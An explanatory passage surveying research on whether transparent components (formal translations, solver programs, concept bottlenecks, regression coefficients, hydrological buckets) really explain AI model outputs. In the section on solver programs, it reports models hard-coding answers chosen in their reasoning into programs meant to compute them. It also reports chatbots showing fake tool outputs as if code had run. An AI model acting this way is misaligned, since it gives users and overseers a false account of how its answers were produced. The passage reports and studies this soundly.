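A right answer can also hide a wrong translation, just as it can hide a reasoning shortcut. *LOGICPO* (2025) found this with either-or sentences. Suppose a key is either in the drawer or on the shelf, and it isn't in the drawer. The solver will conclude that the key is on the shelf even if the formula wrongly allows it to be in both places.

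The most careful measurements come from mathematics, because proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) call a formal statement a "translation failure" if Lean accepts it but it doesn't match the original problem. A prover may then find a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They reviewed machine translations of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. An automated judge had approved 97% of the translations by one system, Herald, while human reviewers approved 66%. For another system, Kimina, the figures were about 98% and 89%.

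The number of attempts probably explains part of the gap. Each translator had 128 tries per problem, which gave the judge many chances to approve a bad translation. With a single try, the judge was stricter than the humans, approving 58.6% of Kimina's translations of the test problems, while the humans approved 88.1%.

Ospanov and colleagues also ran translators and provers together. The best pair produced an accepted proof for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% when proofs of heavily simplified problems were not counted. Much of this drop came from the benchmark, where the formal and English versions of more than half the problems did not match. A typical simplification was to restrict a problem about all real numbers to non-negative numbers. On a corrected benchmark, the same pair scored 69.7%.

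Experts also make these mistakes. *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written formal statements and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) had earlier corrected ProofNet and found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries, partly by running an automatic prover and checking whether its proofs relied on flaws in the statements that human readers had missed.

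No program can fully automate this check, because one of the two things to compare is a sentence in ordinary language. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that a mathematical statement takes its meaning from the surrounding text and from unwritten conventions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that ambiguous sentences may have no single correct formula.

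Partial checks help. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests a formula by its consequences. For example, "only staff may enter" implies that Ben, who is not staff, may not enter, while "all staff may enter" does not. The paper's program generates such test statements from the original sentence and uses a prover to determine how each relates to the formula. On 2,183 pairs of English and formal statements, it caught 89.6% of the translations that changed the meaning and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. Lean's check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2% of the changed meanings, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%.

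*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes another check, which translates a formula back into English and then into logic again. If the two formulas disagree, the meaning changed during translation. But all such methods rely on a language model to read the English, so a misreading that recurs at every stage can go undetected. *HyperLogic* (2026) presents a benchmark built with translations by two models and expert review, and states that shared misinterpretations may remain in it.

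### Programs that print an answer already chosen

Even if the formulas represent the problem correctly, the solver may have nothing left to do. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they write any code. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 traces and programs from three such models on scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. A separate language model labelled them, and its labels matched reference labels in at least 90% of the cases checked.

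In 85% of the traces, the model started solving the problem itself, although it had been told to leave that to the program. Most programs still computed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) took at least part of it from the trace. Of these, 47 printed the answer, 88 hard-coded some of the decisions, and 28 searched in an order that led to the answer chosen in the trace. One model on one task accounted for 40 of the 47, so the rate may be very different for other models and tasks.

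A program consisting of the line "print: meet Anthony at 13:15" is readable but does not explain how the answer was found. An intervention that changes the hours when Anthony is free reveals the hard-coding, because a program that searches will find another time, while this one will print 13:15 again. Checking only whether answers are correct does not reveal it, because all 26 hard-coded programs with a correct answer in the trace passed. When the trace was wrong, none of 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct answer, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. But 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because both reflected the same misreading.

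Warnings in the prompt reduced this solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. The model had to write its program with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the real names and times only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the traces in two scheduling tasks, with no loss of accuracy. It also prevents hard-coded answers, since the model never receives the values, but it works only for problems whose values can be separated from their structure.

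### When the final answer departs from the result

In other systems, the model reads the tool's result and then continues its own reasoning, so the result may not determine the answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the smallest distance *a* between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The Python interpreter correctly returned 17 for *a*², but the model answered 18, the value it had reached in its own reasoning.

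A language model audited more than 32,000 cases from open models trained to write code while solving mathematics problems. Of the wrong answers, 40% to 60% involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's result, and in over half of these conflicts the final answer followed the reasoning. Across four models and four datasets, at least 15% of errors in every case came from the model disregarding a correct result. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the largest current systems.

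Disregarding a tool is sometimes right. If the model had typed −8 instead of −9 in the curve's formula, the interpreter would have returned 15, the correct result for that code but not for the question. A model that noticed the slip should reject the 15. For this reason Xu and colleagues do not tell the model to accept every result. Their method estimates how confident the model was in the code:

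confidence = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *p*ᵢ is the highest probability the model assigned to any token (a word or piece of code) at position *i*. One doubtful token lowers this score more than it would an ordinary average. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62, while their average is 0.70. Above a threshold, the system instructs the model to accept the result, and below it, to reconsider both the code and the reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. Confidence is still only a rough guide, since a model can be confident in a wrong translation.

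*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found that models were redoing Python's calculations by hand. To stop this, it inserted a hint that there was no need to doubt the calculations. Python's arithmetic can be trusted, but the code the model wrote may still be wrong.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited readable intermediate results to test whether models base their decisions on them. In one of the four tasks, a model marked a chemistry answer against a rubric of true-or-false items and then gave a total score. They flipped entries in the rubric and asked for the score again. On a fact-checking task, the 12 models' verdicts matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but matched both before and after an edit only 49% of the time. This gap was 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Models also followed edits that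 introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. When an external tool computed the decision from the checklist, most of the problem disappeared.

Sometimes a language model's output implies that a tool ran when none did. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes two conversations in which a chatbot displayed code followed by a supposed output, as if it had executed the code. *CodeV* (2025) found an image model reasoning about a "cropped image" without having cropped anything. A log kept by the software that runs the tools would show in both cases that no tool had run.

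These failures don't mean that most tool calls contribute nothing to the answer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers left a successful program and its output in the conversation but told the model that it could run no more code. The model gained little, even with three chances to revise its next answer, so the improvement had come from running the code.

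### What a checked proof establishes

A proof that passes Lean's checks establishes the formal statement, however the network found it. The network may have adapted a proof from its training data or succeeded on one of a thousand attempts, and the finished proof could be the same in either case. Lean therefore verifies the proof but does not make the network interpretable.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws a similar distinction for written reasoning: a faithful explanation need not be logically sound, because the model may have reasoned badly. A faithful account of a search for a proof would include the false starts and lucky guesses that the proof leaves out.

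For many purposes, verifying a result is more valuable than knowing how the network found it. An engineer who wants to know whether a program can ever divide by zero needs a proof and can ignore how it was discovered. The discovery process matters more to someone who wants to predict which problems the network will fail on next, and a collection of correct proofs gives only indirect evidence about that.

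Neither one shows whether the formal statement matches the question. To check that, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though usually not the much longer proof. Experts wrote ProofNet's statements by hand, and the mistakes in them suggest that even this shorter reading is easy to get wrong.

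## Paths that bypass the transparent component

Even if every symbol in a transparent component means what its label indicates, the input may affect the answer through another path, which researchers call a side channel. In the imaginary lender's system, a side channel ran from the applicant's photograph to a number added to the published points. Engineers often build side channels into concept models on purpose, so whether a model meets the coverage condition depends on how much they affect the answer.

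### Why designers add side channels

The named concepts rarely contain everything the task needs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small pictures of ten kinds of clothes, shoes and bags. Its concepts sort these into six groups. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all "tops", so a model given only the group must give all three the same label, which is correct for only one of them. Across the ten kinds, the best possible accuracy is 60%. The paper's model reached 57.10% from the concepts alone and 92.43% with a side channel, almost the same as an ordinary network (92.68%).

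Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the same effect on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. With all 85 available concepts, a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts was within a point of an ordinary network. They then kept only nine concepts:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted concepts only | 68.20% |
| Linear formula given the true concepts | 76.20% |
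| Predicted concepts and 20 unlabelled units | 91.77% |
| Ordinary network | 92.50% |

Perfect concept detection would have improved the model's score by about 8 points but still left it 16 points behind the ordinary network. Most of the loss therefore came from using only nine concepts.

### One structure, several forms

Debot and Marra show that these models all have the same general structure. One function predicts the concepts *c* from the input *x*, another predicts the contents of the side channel *z* from the same input, and a predictor combines the two into an answer *y*:

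P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) · P(*z* | *x*) · P(*y* | *c*, *z*)

where the sum runs over all possible values of *c* and *z*. In many models the networks produce a single value for each, so the sum reduces to one calculation. The main difference between designs is the form of *z*.

- **Residual units** are unlabelled numbers that enter the predictor alongside the concept scores, like the 500 in Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model.
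- **Embeddings** are the paired lists of numbers in concept embedding models. The model mixes the two lists according to the concept score, so a score of 0.9 gives nine parts of one and one part of the other. Only the score has a human meaning.
- **An additive correction** is a number that a network computes from the whole input and adds to the result of a readable formula, as at the lender.

For Debot and Marra, side channels also include rules that a network selects for each input, even if anyone can read the rules.

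### A readable formula with an unreadable input

In this structure, Debot and Marra's functional interpretability concerns the predictor, and their representation interpretability concerns its inputs. Their example is a linear formula whose inputs are concepts and one unnamed neuron that encodes the answer. Training may give the neuron a large weight and every concept a weight of zero. A reader can then follow the whole formula but learns only that the answer equals the neuron. Conversely, if the neuron is constant and a large network combines the concepts, only the concepts affect the answer, but nobody can follow how.

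Displaying the formula's weights establishes only functional interpretability. According to Debot and Marra, designers have focused on this kind of interpretability and on accuracy, without measuring how much the predictions depend on the unnamed inputs.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra run each model in two modes. In the default mode, *z* comes from the input. In the bottleneck mode, they replace *z* with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer.

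Suppose the answers match for 600 of 1,000 test photographs, so the score is 60%. The score over all photographs of that kind may be somewhat different, and Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the likely error:

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

where *n* is the number of test photographs. For a 95% interval, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, which gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*) = √(3.689 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

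The interval is therefore 60% plus or minus 4.3 points, or roughly 56% to 64%. The paper gives 58% to 62% for the same example, which does not follow from its formula. With a margin of two points, the right-hand side is about 0.90, so the inequality guarantees only 10% confidence. A margin that narrow would require about 4,600 photographs. The calculation also assumes that future photographs come from the same source as the test set.

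The SIS is easy to understand, but a high score can be misleading when one answer is very common. If 80% of the faces in a collection are young, a model that always answers "young" in bottleneck mode will agree with an accurate default mode about 80% of the time, even though the concepts contribute nothing. The score also doesn't measure influence that leaves the answer unchanged, such as a side channel raising the model's confidence from 55% to 99%.

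Running both modes is also useful for individual cases. If the photograph changes the lender's decision for five applicants in 100, the score is a reassuring 95%, but doing so for each application would identify those five. A display could then warn the reader that the published points do not explain these decisions.

### Containing information and using it

Some researchers have instead tried to keep the side channel from repeating what the concepts already contain. Zabounidis and colleagues take this approach in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), and propose three interventions to test the result. If the list of concepts is complete, they expect the following:

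| Intervention | Result if the model works as intended |
|---|---|
| Insert the true concepts | Performs like a bottleneck model without leakage |
| Insert random concepts | Accuracy falls to nearly random |
| Insert random values in the side channel | Accuracy stays about the same |

A model that passes the first test could fail the second, for example if the side channel determined every answer correctly. The third test is harder to interpret when the list is incomplete, because a side channel that supplies missing information should affect accuracy.

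Debot and Marra argue that removing the overlap doesn't guarantee that predictions come from the concepts alone, because the side channel can still carry everything about the answer that the concepts lack. They also argue that removing it isn't necessary, since a predictor may ignore the side channel even when the overlap is large.

They make a similar objection to the completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, which estimates how much of the information needed for the task is in the concepts. If the concepts are complete and the unnamed neuron encodes an answer derived from them, the score is a perfect 1, because the neuron adds no new information. But if the formula gives all its weight to the neuron, the final step doesn't use the concepts shown to the user. Running the model in bottleneck mode would reveal this.

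### Why a simple formula may need a side channel

A model may need a side channel even when the concepts determine the answer, if its formula is too simple to combine them. Debot and Marra's example is the exclusive-or of two concepts. A linear formula starts with a constant *b*, adds *w*₁ if the first concept is present and *w*₂ if the second is, and answers yes if the total is above zero. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

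| Concepts present | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | *b* ≤ 0 |
| First only | yes | *b* + *w*₁ > 0 |
| Second only | yes | *b* + *w*₂ > 0 |
| Both | no | *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0, while adding the other two gives 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0, so no choice of weights satisfies both.

A side channel solves the problem with two unnamed units, one that is on when only the first concept is present and one that is on when only the second is. The formula only adds the two units together, so the reasoning happens in the network.

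Choosing a simpler predictor to make a model easier to read can therefore make the model rely more on uninterpretable quantities. A neural network could compute exclusive-or from the concepts alone, which would preserve representation interpretability but lose functional interpretability. A short logic rule would preserve both, if training can find it.

### Side channels that models did not need

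Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. The first, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with concepts such as blond hair and beard. The models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive, which these concepts do not fully determine. The second, MNIST-Addition, consists of the digit sums described earlier, where knowing the two digits is enough to get the answer. The researchers used hard concept scores to avoid leakage.

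Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS. Even those that combined the digits with a neural network did, although they could compute the sum from the concepts without the side channel. Nothing in their training discouraged them from using it.

Some of these low scores may be due to the test itself. For models with embeddings, the researchers replaced *z* with its average, which the predictor might never have encountered in training. A changed answer could reflect this unfamiliar input as well as the loss of useful information. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition is meant to exclude this problem.

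Debot and Marra's remedy avoids this problem by training the model for both modes. They subtract from the training objective a penalty proportional to the difference between the two modes' predictions, and they let the model learn the fixed value that replaces *z*. With this penalty, the models that combined the digits with a neural network added accurately without the side channel. Linear models were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, for the reason that exclusive-or illustrates.

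On CelebA, the penalty reduced the linear model's accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units, which were replaced by concepts such as grey hair when the penalty was added. The total weight also shifted towards the concepts, so the change was not limited to a few large weights.

The small loss of accuracy probably depends on how much information the concepts already contain about the answer. In the clothing example, no penalty could make a model independent of its side channel and keep accuracy above 60%. A designer can use the completeness check that Parisini and colleagues recommend to find out whether the concepts contain enough information.

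### Switching the side channel off during training

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a different method, dropout, which switches off the entire side channel at random during training. In those rounds the model has only the concepts to work with, so it must use them. They found that switching the channel off about 80% of the time worked well as a default.

They also measure how much each path contributes, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result between contributors. With two contributors, each one's value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the other is already present. If φ_c is the value of the concepts and φ_z that of the side channel, then

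concept channel importance = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z)

Suppose the concepts alone improve a model's performance by 50 points over guessing, the side channel alone by 80, and both together by 82. The concepts add 50 points on their own but only 2 on top of the side channel, an average of 26. The side channel adds 80 on its own and 32 on top of the concepts, an average of 56. The importance of the concepts is their share of the total improvement, 26/82, or about 0.32.

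Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping the importance of the concepts above 0.5. When it is close to zero, correcting the concepts has no effect on the answer. In their experiments on clothing, models with higher concept importance gained more from corrections. On the bird photographs, removing up to 55% of the concepts barely changed accuracy, because the side channel compensated for the missing concepts. With heavy dropout, concept importance stayed above 0.5 even when only about a tenth of the concepts were left, but with light dropout it fell below 0.5 once about 40% were removed.

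A threshold of 0.5 is lenient because the unnamed path can still contribute almost half of the performance. The average also hides differences between answers. In the clothing model, the side-channel units for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied widely from picture to picture, while those for trousers and dresses hardly changed. The concepts therefore explain an answer of "trousers" almost completely. For "shirt", they explain why the model chose a top, but the side channel determines which top. Reporting coverage separately for each answer would show this difference.

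Debot and Marra tried a similar form of dropout on CelebA, and it raised the SIS less than their penalty did. Dropout trains a model to work without the side channel but doesn't penalize it for relying on the channel when it is available, as it always is in ordinary use.

### Corrections that leave the side channel unchanged

A side channel can also interfere with the control condition, because correcting a concept usually leaves *z* unchanged. Marcou and colleagues tested this on birds, using only 22 concepts. A model with 20 unlabelled units improved as they corrected its concepts. A model with 500 units and no special training kept almost the same accuracy however many concepts they corrected. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, so measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

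The training term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage restored the larger model's response to corrections. But it rewards the model for being right after someone has corrected every concept, and few users will check dozens of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined the effect of correcting only some of the concepts. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

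With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the average error in 91.2% of these sequences rose at some point above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty for every correction that increased the error reduced this share to 51.4%. Most of the increases were small. The largest in each sequence averaged 0.0054 on the scale of the training error with the original term, and 0.0004 with the added penalty. Verghese and colleagues also use constructed examples to prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large, even when the localization condition is met exactly and the sufficiency condition is met arbitrarily closely.

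The likely reason is that the predictor learns which concept scores and side-channel values occur together, including concept scores that are wrong. Suppose the network regularly scores the dark brown wings of one species as black, and an unlabelled side-channel unit responds to that species' plumage. The predictor can learn that "black wings" together with a high value for this unit indicates the brown species. A user who corrects the wing colour creates a combination that never occurred in training, and the predictor may then predict the wrong species.

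Marcou and colleagues try to avoid such combinations by updating the side channel along with the concepts. Their model treats the scores and the unlabelled units as correlated random quantities with a joint normal distribution. With one concept *c* and one unit *r*, a correction changes the expected value of the unit as follows:

new *r* = old *r* + [cov(*c*, *r*) / var(*c*)] · (corrected *c* − predicted *c*)

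If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept score by 4 raises the unit by 2. Combined with a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, this adjustment gave 68.20% accuracy on the birds with 22 concepts, compared with 64.77% for an ordinary network. Accuracy rose above 90% after all the concepts were set to their true values. The method depends on how strongly the model has learned to connect the concept and the unit, and Marcou and colleagues warn that this connection can be weak. The units also remain unlabelled, so a designer still has to measure how much of the answer they account for.

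### Coefficients that a network can cancel

In regression, the same problem can make a readable coefficient almost meaningless. Statisticians like linear formulas because each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its variable rises by 1 and everything else stays the same. A semi-structured network keeps this formula for some variables and adds a neural network for the rest. For example, it might predict an apartment's rent by adding a linear effect of the number of beds to the output of a network that processes the description and photographs.

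The trouble starts when the network can also see *x*, or work it out from other inputs. The model is then

*y* = *bx* + *f*(*x*)

and *f* can absorb any change in *b*. If the true relationship is *y* = 2*x*, these two versions fit equally well:

| *b* | *f*(*x*) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2*x* |
| −1 | 3*x* | 2*x* |

A reader of the first version would conclude that *x* increases the prediction, and a reader of the second would conclude that *x* decreases it. Both versions give the same prediction for every input, so more data cannot determine the coefficient of *x*. Statisticians call such a coefficient non-identifiable. A score based on switching off the network would also be misleading, because it would rate the first version as fully independent of the network and the second as highly dependent on it.

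The *deepregression* paper (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the effect on 1,000 artificial data points with a true slope of 2. Ordinary linear regression estimated the slope at 2.010. Adding a network that also received *x* lowered the estimate to 0.907, because the network had learned the rest of the slope. In larger simulations, *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) found that the typical error in the coefficients was usually above 1.5, as large as the average coefficient.

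The remedy is orthogonalisation, which Rügamer, Kolb and Klein introduced for these networks in *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020). It removes from the network's output everything that a linear formula in *x* could express. With a single variable and no constant term, the calculation is

*a* = Σ *x*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *x*ᵢ²

new *b* = *b* + *a*, new *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *ax*

where the sums run over the training data. In the second version above, *a* is 3, so *b* becomes 2 and nothing remains in the network. In the experiment with 1,000 points, orthogonalisation brought the coefficient to 2.002.

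The original method applies this step throughout training, which can restrict the network too much. Training usually uses small batches, and if a batch has fewer data points than the formula has variables, a linear formula can reproduce any output on that batch, leaving nothing for the network to learn. On a benchmark about the noise of aircraft wings, the average squared error was at least 113 with this method and at most 23 for an ordinary network. Rügamer's 2023 version trains the model without this step and applies it once at the end. The step then only moves part of the prediction from one term to the other, so the predictions stay the same. The error on that benchmark was between 6 and 14.

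Orthogonalisation gives *b* a unique and fairly clear meaning. After the final adjustment, *b* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's own predictions over the training data. The network captures what a straight line cannot, such as curves and interactions between variables.

The adjusted coefficient describes the model over a particular set of data, so it doesn't always give the change in the prediction when the input rises by 1, which is how a coefficient is usually interpreted. Suppose a model predicts *x*³ and the training data are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The adjusted coefficient is 34/10, or 3.4, but the prediction rises by 1 between 0 and 1 and by 7 between 1 and 2. If the training data were only −1, 0 and 1, the coefficient would be 1.

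The adjusted coefficient can also fail the intervention test. For example, a model might predict the length of a hospital stay from the patient's age and an x-ray, with a formula that gives age a weight of zero and a network that sees only the x-ray. Older patients tend to have more bone damage, so the network's output rises with age in the data. The final adjustment moves this trend to the formula, and the coefficient for age becomes positive. The coefficient correctly describes how predictions differ between older and younger patients, but entering a different age with the same x-ray would not change the prediction.

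Orthogonalisation also lets a designer report coverage, the share of the variation in the predictions that comes from the readable part. It removes the overlap between the two parts, so their variances add up. The share is uninformative if the formula has more variables than there are data points, because the formula can then absorb the network's entire output.

Rügamer tried the method on records of about 120 million US flights between 1987 and 2008, using a model that combined readable curves with a network to predict delays. The method made little difference for most variables, but the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times became noticeably larger once it had recovered what the network had learned about them. Someone reading the original curves would have underestimated how much the time of day mattered to the predictions.

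## Transparent components whose settings a network chooses

Even without a side channel, a network can determine the answer by choosing the transparent component's settings for each case. For example, it can compute the bird formula's weights from the photograph. The control condition is meant to rule this out, and some of the most detailed tests of that condition come from river forecasting.

### Wrong storage, right flow

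Hydrologists often predict rivers with water-balance models, which treat the land that drains into a river (its basin) as a few connected buckets. Rain fills the buckets, evaporation and outflow empty them, and no water appears or vanishes. In the simplest version, the daily outflow is a fraction *k* of the water in a bucket:

flow = *k* × storage

Both quantities are in millimetres, as if the water were spread evenly over the basin. Traditionally *k* stays fixed, but in many recent hybrids a neural network uses weather data to set *k* and the other parameters each day.

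Suppose a basin really holds 100 mm and *k* is 0.1, so 10 mm flows out. A model that has only 50 mm in its bucket gives the same flow if *k* is 0.2. With a fixed *k*, the error would show on the next dry day, because the real basin would release 9 mm and the model 8 mm. A network that can change *k* every day can hide it:

| Dry day | Real storage | Real *k* | Model's storage | Network's *k* | Flow in both |
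|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 mm | 0.100 | 50 mm | 0.200 | 10.0 mm |
| 2 | 90 mm | 0.100 | 40 mm | 0.225 | 9.0 mm |
| 3 | 81 mm | 0.100 | 31 mm | 0.261 | 8.1 mm |

The predicted flow is right every day, but the explanation is wrong. In the model, the basin releases a growing fraction of its water each day as it dries out, while the true fraction never changes. Correcting the storage to the true 100 mm on the first day makes the prediction worse, doubling the flow to 20 mm.

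Conservation of water limits how long the misleading match can last. By the seventh dry day, the real basin releases 5.3 mm, but the model has only 3.1 mm left. A network that also controls evaporation could postpone this shortfall by keeping more water in the bucket beforehand.

### Good forecasts from implausible buckets

Dapeng Feng and colleagues, who built a hybrid of this kind in 2022, warned that such a model might become a variant of the neural network rather than a meaningful description of a basin. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested this on 669 British basins in *To bucket or not to bucket?*. They trained their models on weather and river flow from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on 1998 to 2008.

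Their ordinary water-balance model had eight parameters and five stores, one for snow, one for soil and three for water flowing towards the river at different speeds. They also built two models that should have been worse. One replaced all five stores with a single bucket. The other, called "NonSense", sent rain into the slow groundwater store first and into the soil last.

The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

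NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the river's average flow scores 0. The median scores across the basins were:

| Water-balance model | Fixed parameters | Daily parameters from a network |
|---|---|---|
| Five stores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |

A network that predicted the flow without any buckets scored 0.87. When a network set the parameters, the single bucket did slightly better than the five stores, and NonSense beat the ordinary model with fixed parameters in 60% of basins. A good forecast is therefore very weak evidence that the buckets describe the basin.

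The buckets did constrain the network to some extent. The five-store hybrid scored below zero in 44 basins, compared with three for the network alone, and 37 of those 44 were also the worst basins for the five-store model without a network. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect faulty weather data. If the records miss some of the rain, a network alone can learn to predict the extra flow, but the buckets can release only as much water as the records put into them.

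### Recovering soil moisture

The best evidence for the hybrids comes from soil moisture, which they were not trained to predict. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in the five-store hybrid's soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions, and found a median correlation of 0.86. They concluded that a well-structured model keeps some of its physical meaning when a network chooses its settings.

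However, the correlation was also 0.86 for the five-store model without a network, 0.82 for the one-bucket hybrid and 0.85 for NonSense. Soil moisture depends so strongly on rain and evaporation, which all of these models receive, that even a badly arranged model can follow it. Constant errors also don't affect correlation. In the example above, the model's storage is always 50 mm too low, yet its correlation with the real storage is 1.

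Researchers can also obtain such quantities without a hybrid. In an earlier study, a probe trained to read soil moisture from the internal state of an ordinary network had a median correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, though, the probe needs some soil-moisture data for training.

Acuña Espinoza's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Hydrological Rainfall-Runoff Simulation Using Machine Learning Methods* (2025), describes the interpretability of these models as "more associative than grounded in strict physical principles". It also gives a reason unrelated to explanation for keeping the buckets. In the most extreme floods, the hybrids predicted higher flows than the networks alone, whose output cannot exceed a ceiling fixed during training.

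### Measuring the network's intervention

If a water-balance model described a basin perfectly, its parameters would never have to change. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, therefore measured how much a network varies them. They used entropy, here a measure of how widely a quantity spreads over its possible values:

H = −∫ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) d*x*

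where *p*(*x*) is the density of the parameter's values over time, rescaled so that its permitted range runs from 0 to 1. A parameter that varies evenly over the whole range has an entropy of 0. One that varies evenly over a tenth of the range has an entropy of log 0.1, or about −2.3. The steadier the parameter, the lower its entropy.

The first tests used artificial river flows generated by a one-bucket model with three known parameters. When a network controlled the parameters of that model, the network found the true values and hardly varied them. When the model had the wrong outflow formula, the network varied the parameters with the weather, and the predicted flows still matched the artificial ones. In another test, the model was correct except for an unnecessary threshold, which the network set to zero and left there. A network that can override a correct component therefore doesn't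 necessarily do so, at least when the data contain no noise.

Models with different numbers of parameters are hard to compare, so for real rivers Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured the entropy, or variation, of the network's internal state. If the buckets supplied useful knowledge, a network attached to them should have less to do, and its entropy should be lower than that of a baseline network without buckets. But the baseline had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the five-store hybrid had the lowest in only eight. Surprisingly, NonSense had a lower median entropy than the other two hybrids.

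They examined one basin closely to find out why. In NonSense with fixed parameters, the soil could hold 398.6 mm of water. When the network set the capacity, it averaged 83.5 mm and rose and fell with the amount of water in the soil. Water above the capacity flows straight out, so a soil store that is always full holds nothing back. If it contains 80 mm and the network sets the capacity to 80 mm, another 10 mm of water passes through on the same day. The network also kept the amount of water in the groundwater store almost constant, so three stores in a row behaved much like one, although a diagram of the model would still show all three.

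Low entropy can thus mean either that a component is right or that a network can easily turn it into something else. To tell which, researchers have to look at how the parameters and stores change over time. High entropy is also ambiguous, because a network's internal state may vary for reasons other than compensation, and the hybrids were not equally accurate in every basin. Some changes in the parameters may reflect real changes in the basin. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers introduced varying parameters to represent processes such as plant growth and snow, but warns that these parameters may also compensate for a faulty structure.

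*Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) concludes that claiming interpretability based on the prescribed constraints is "risky at best". The evidence supports this conclusion for this type of hybrid, in which the network sets every parameter every day.

### When several explanations fit equally well

*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement between training runs from different random starting points can be misleading, although researchers often treat it as a sign that the results can be trusted. The paper studies a global hybrid model of the water and carbon cycles. The model's training data include the total water that evaporates from the land, but not the split between water that passes through plants and water that evaporates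 directly from soil and wet leaves.

Across ten ordinary training runs, the estimated share of water that passed through plants ranged over only about 3 percentage points. Gikalo and colleagues then trained ten models together, adding a penalty whenever two of them gave similar values for the water passing through plants. They adjusted each training step so that, to a first approximation, the penalty could not worsen the fit to the observations. With the penalty, the shares ranged over about 49 points, and every model fitted the test data at least as well as the worst ordinary one.

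One of these models could therefore attribute 30% of the evaporation to plants and another nearly 80%, and the observations would not be enough to tell which is right. Hydrologists call this equifinality, and it resembles the problem of non-identifiable coefficients in semi-structured networks. The ordinary runs agreed because training tends to find similar solutions even when others fit the data. Gikalo and colleagues tested only one model and one quantity, but they consider the 49-point difference a lower bound, since their method may not find the most extreme solutions.

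One possible remedy is to give the network less control. *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover* (2026) describes an earlier hybrid whose network inferred a single parameter under additional constraints. However, limiting the network's control can reduce accuracy. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let a network vary just one of the five-store model's eight parameters, the forecasts were only slightly better than with fixed parameters.

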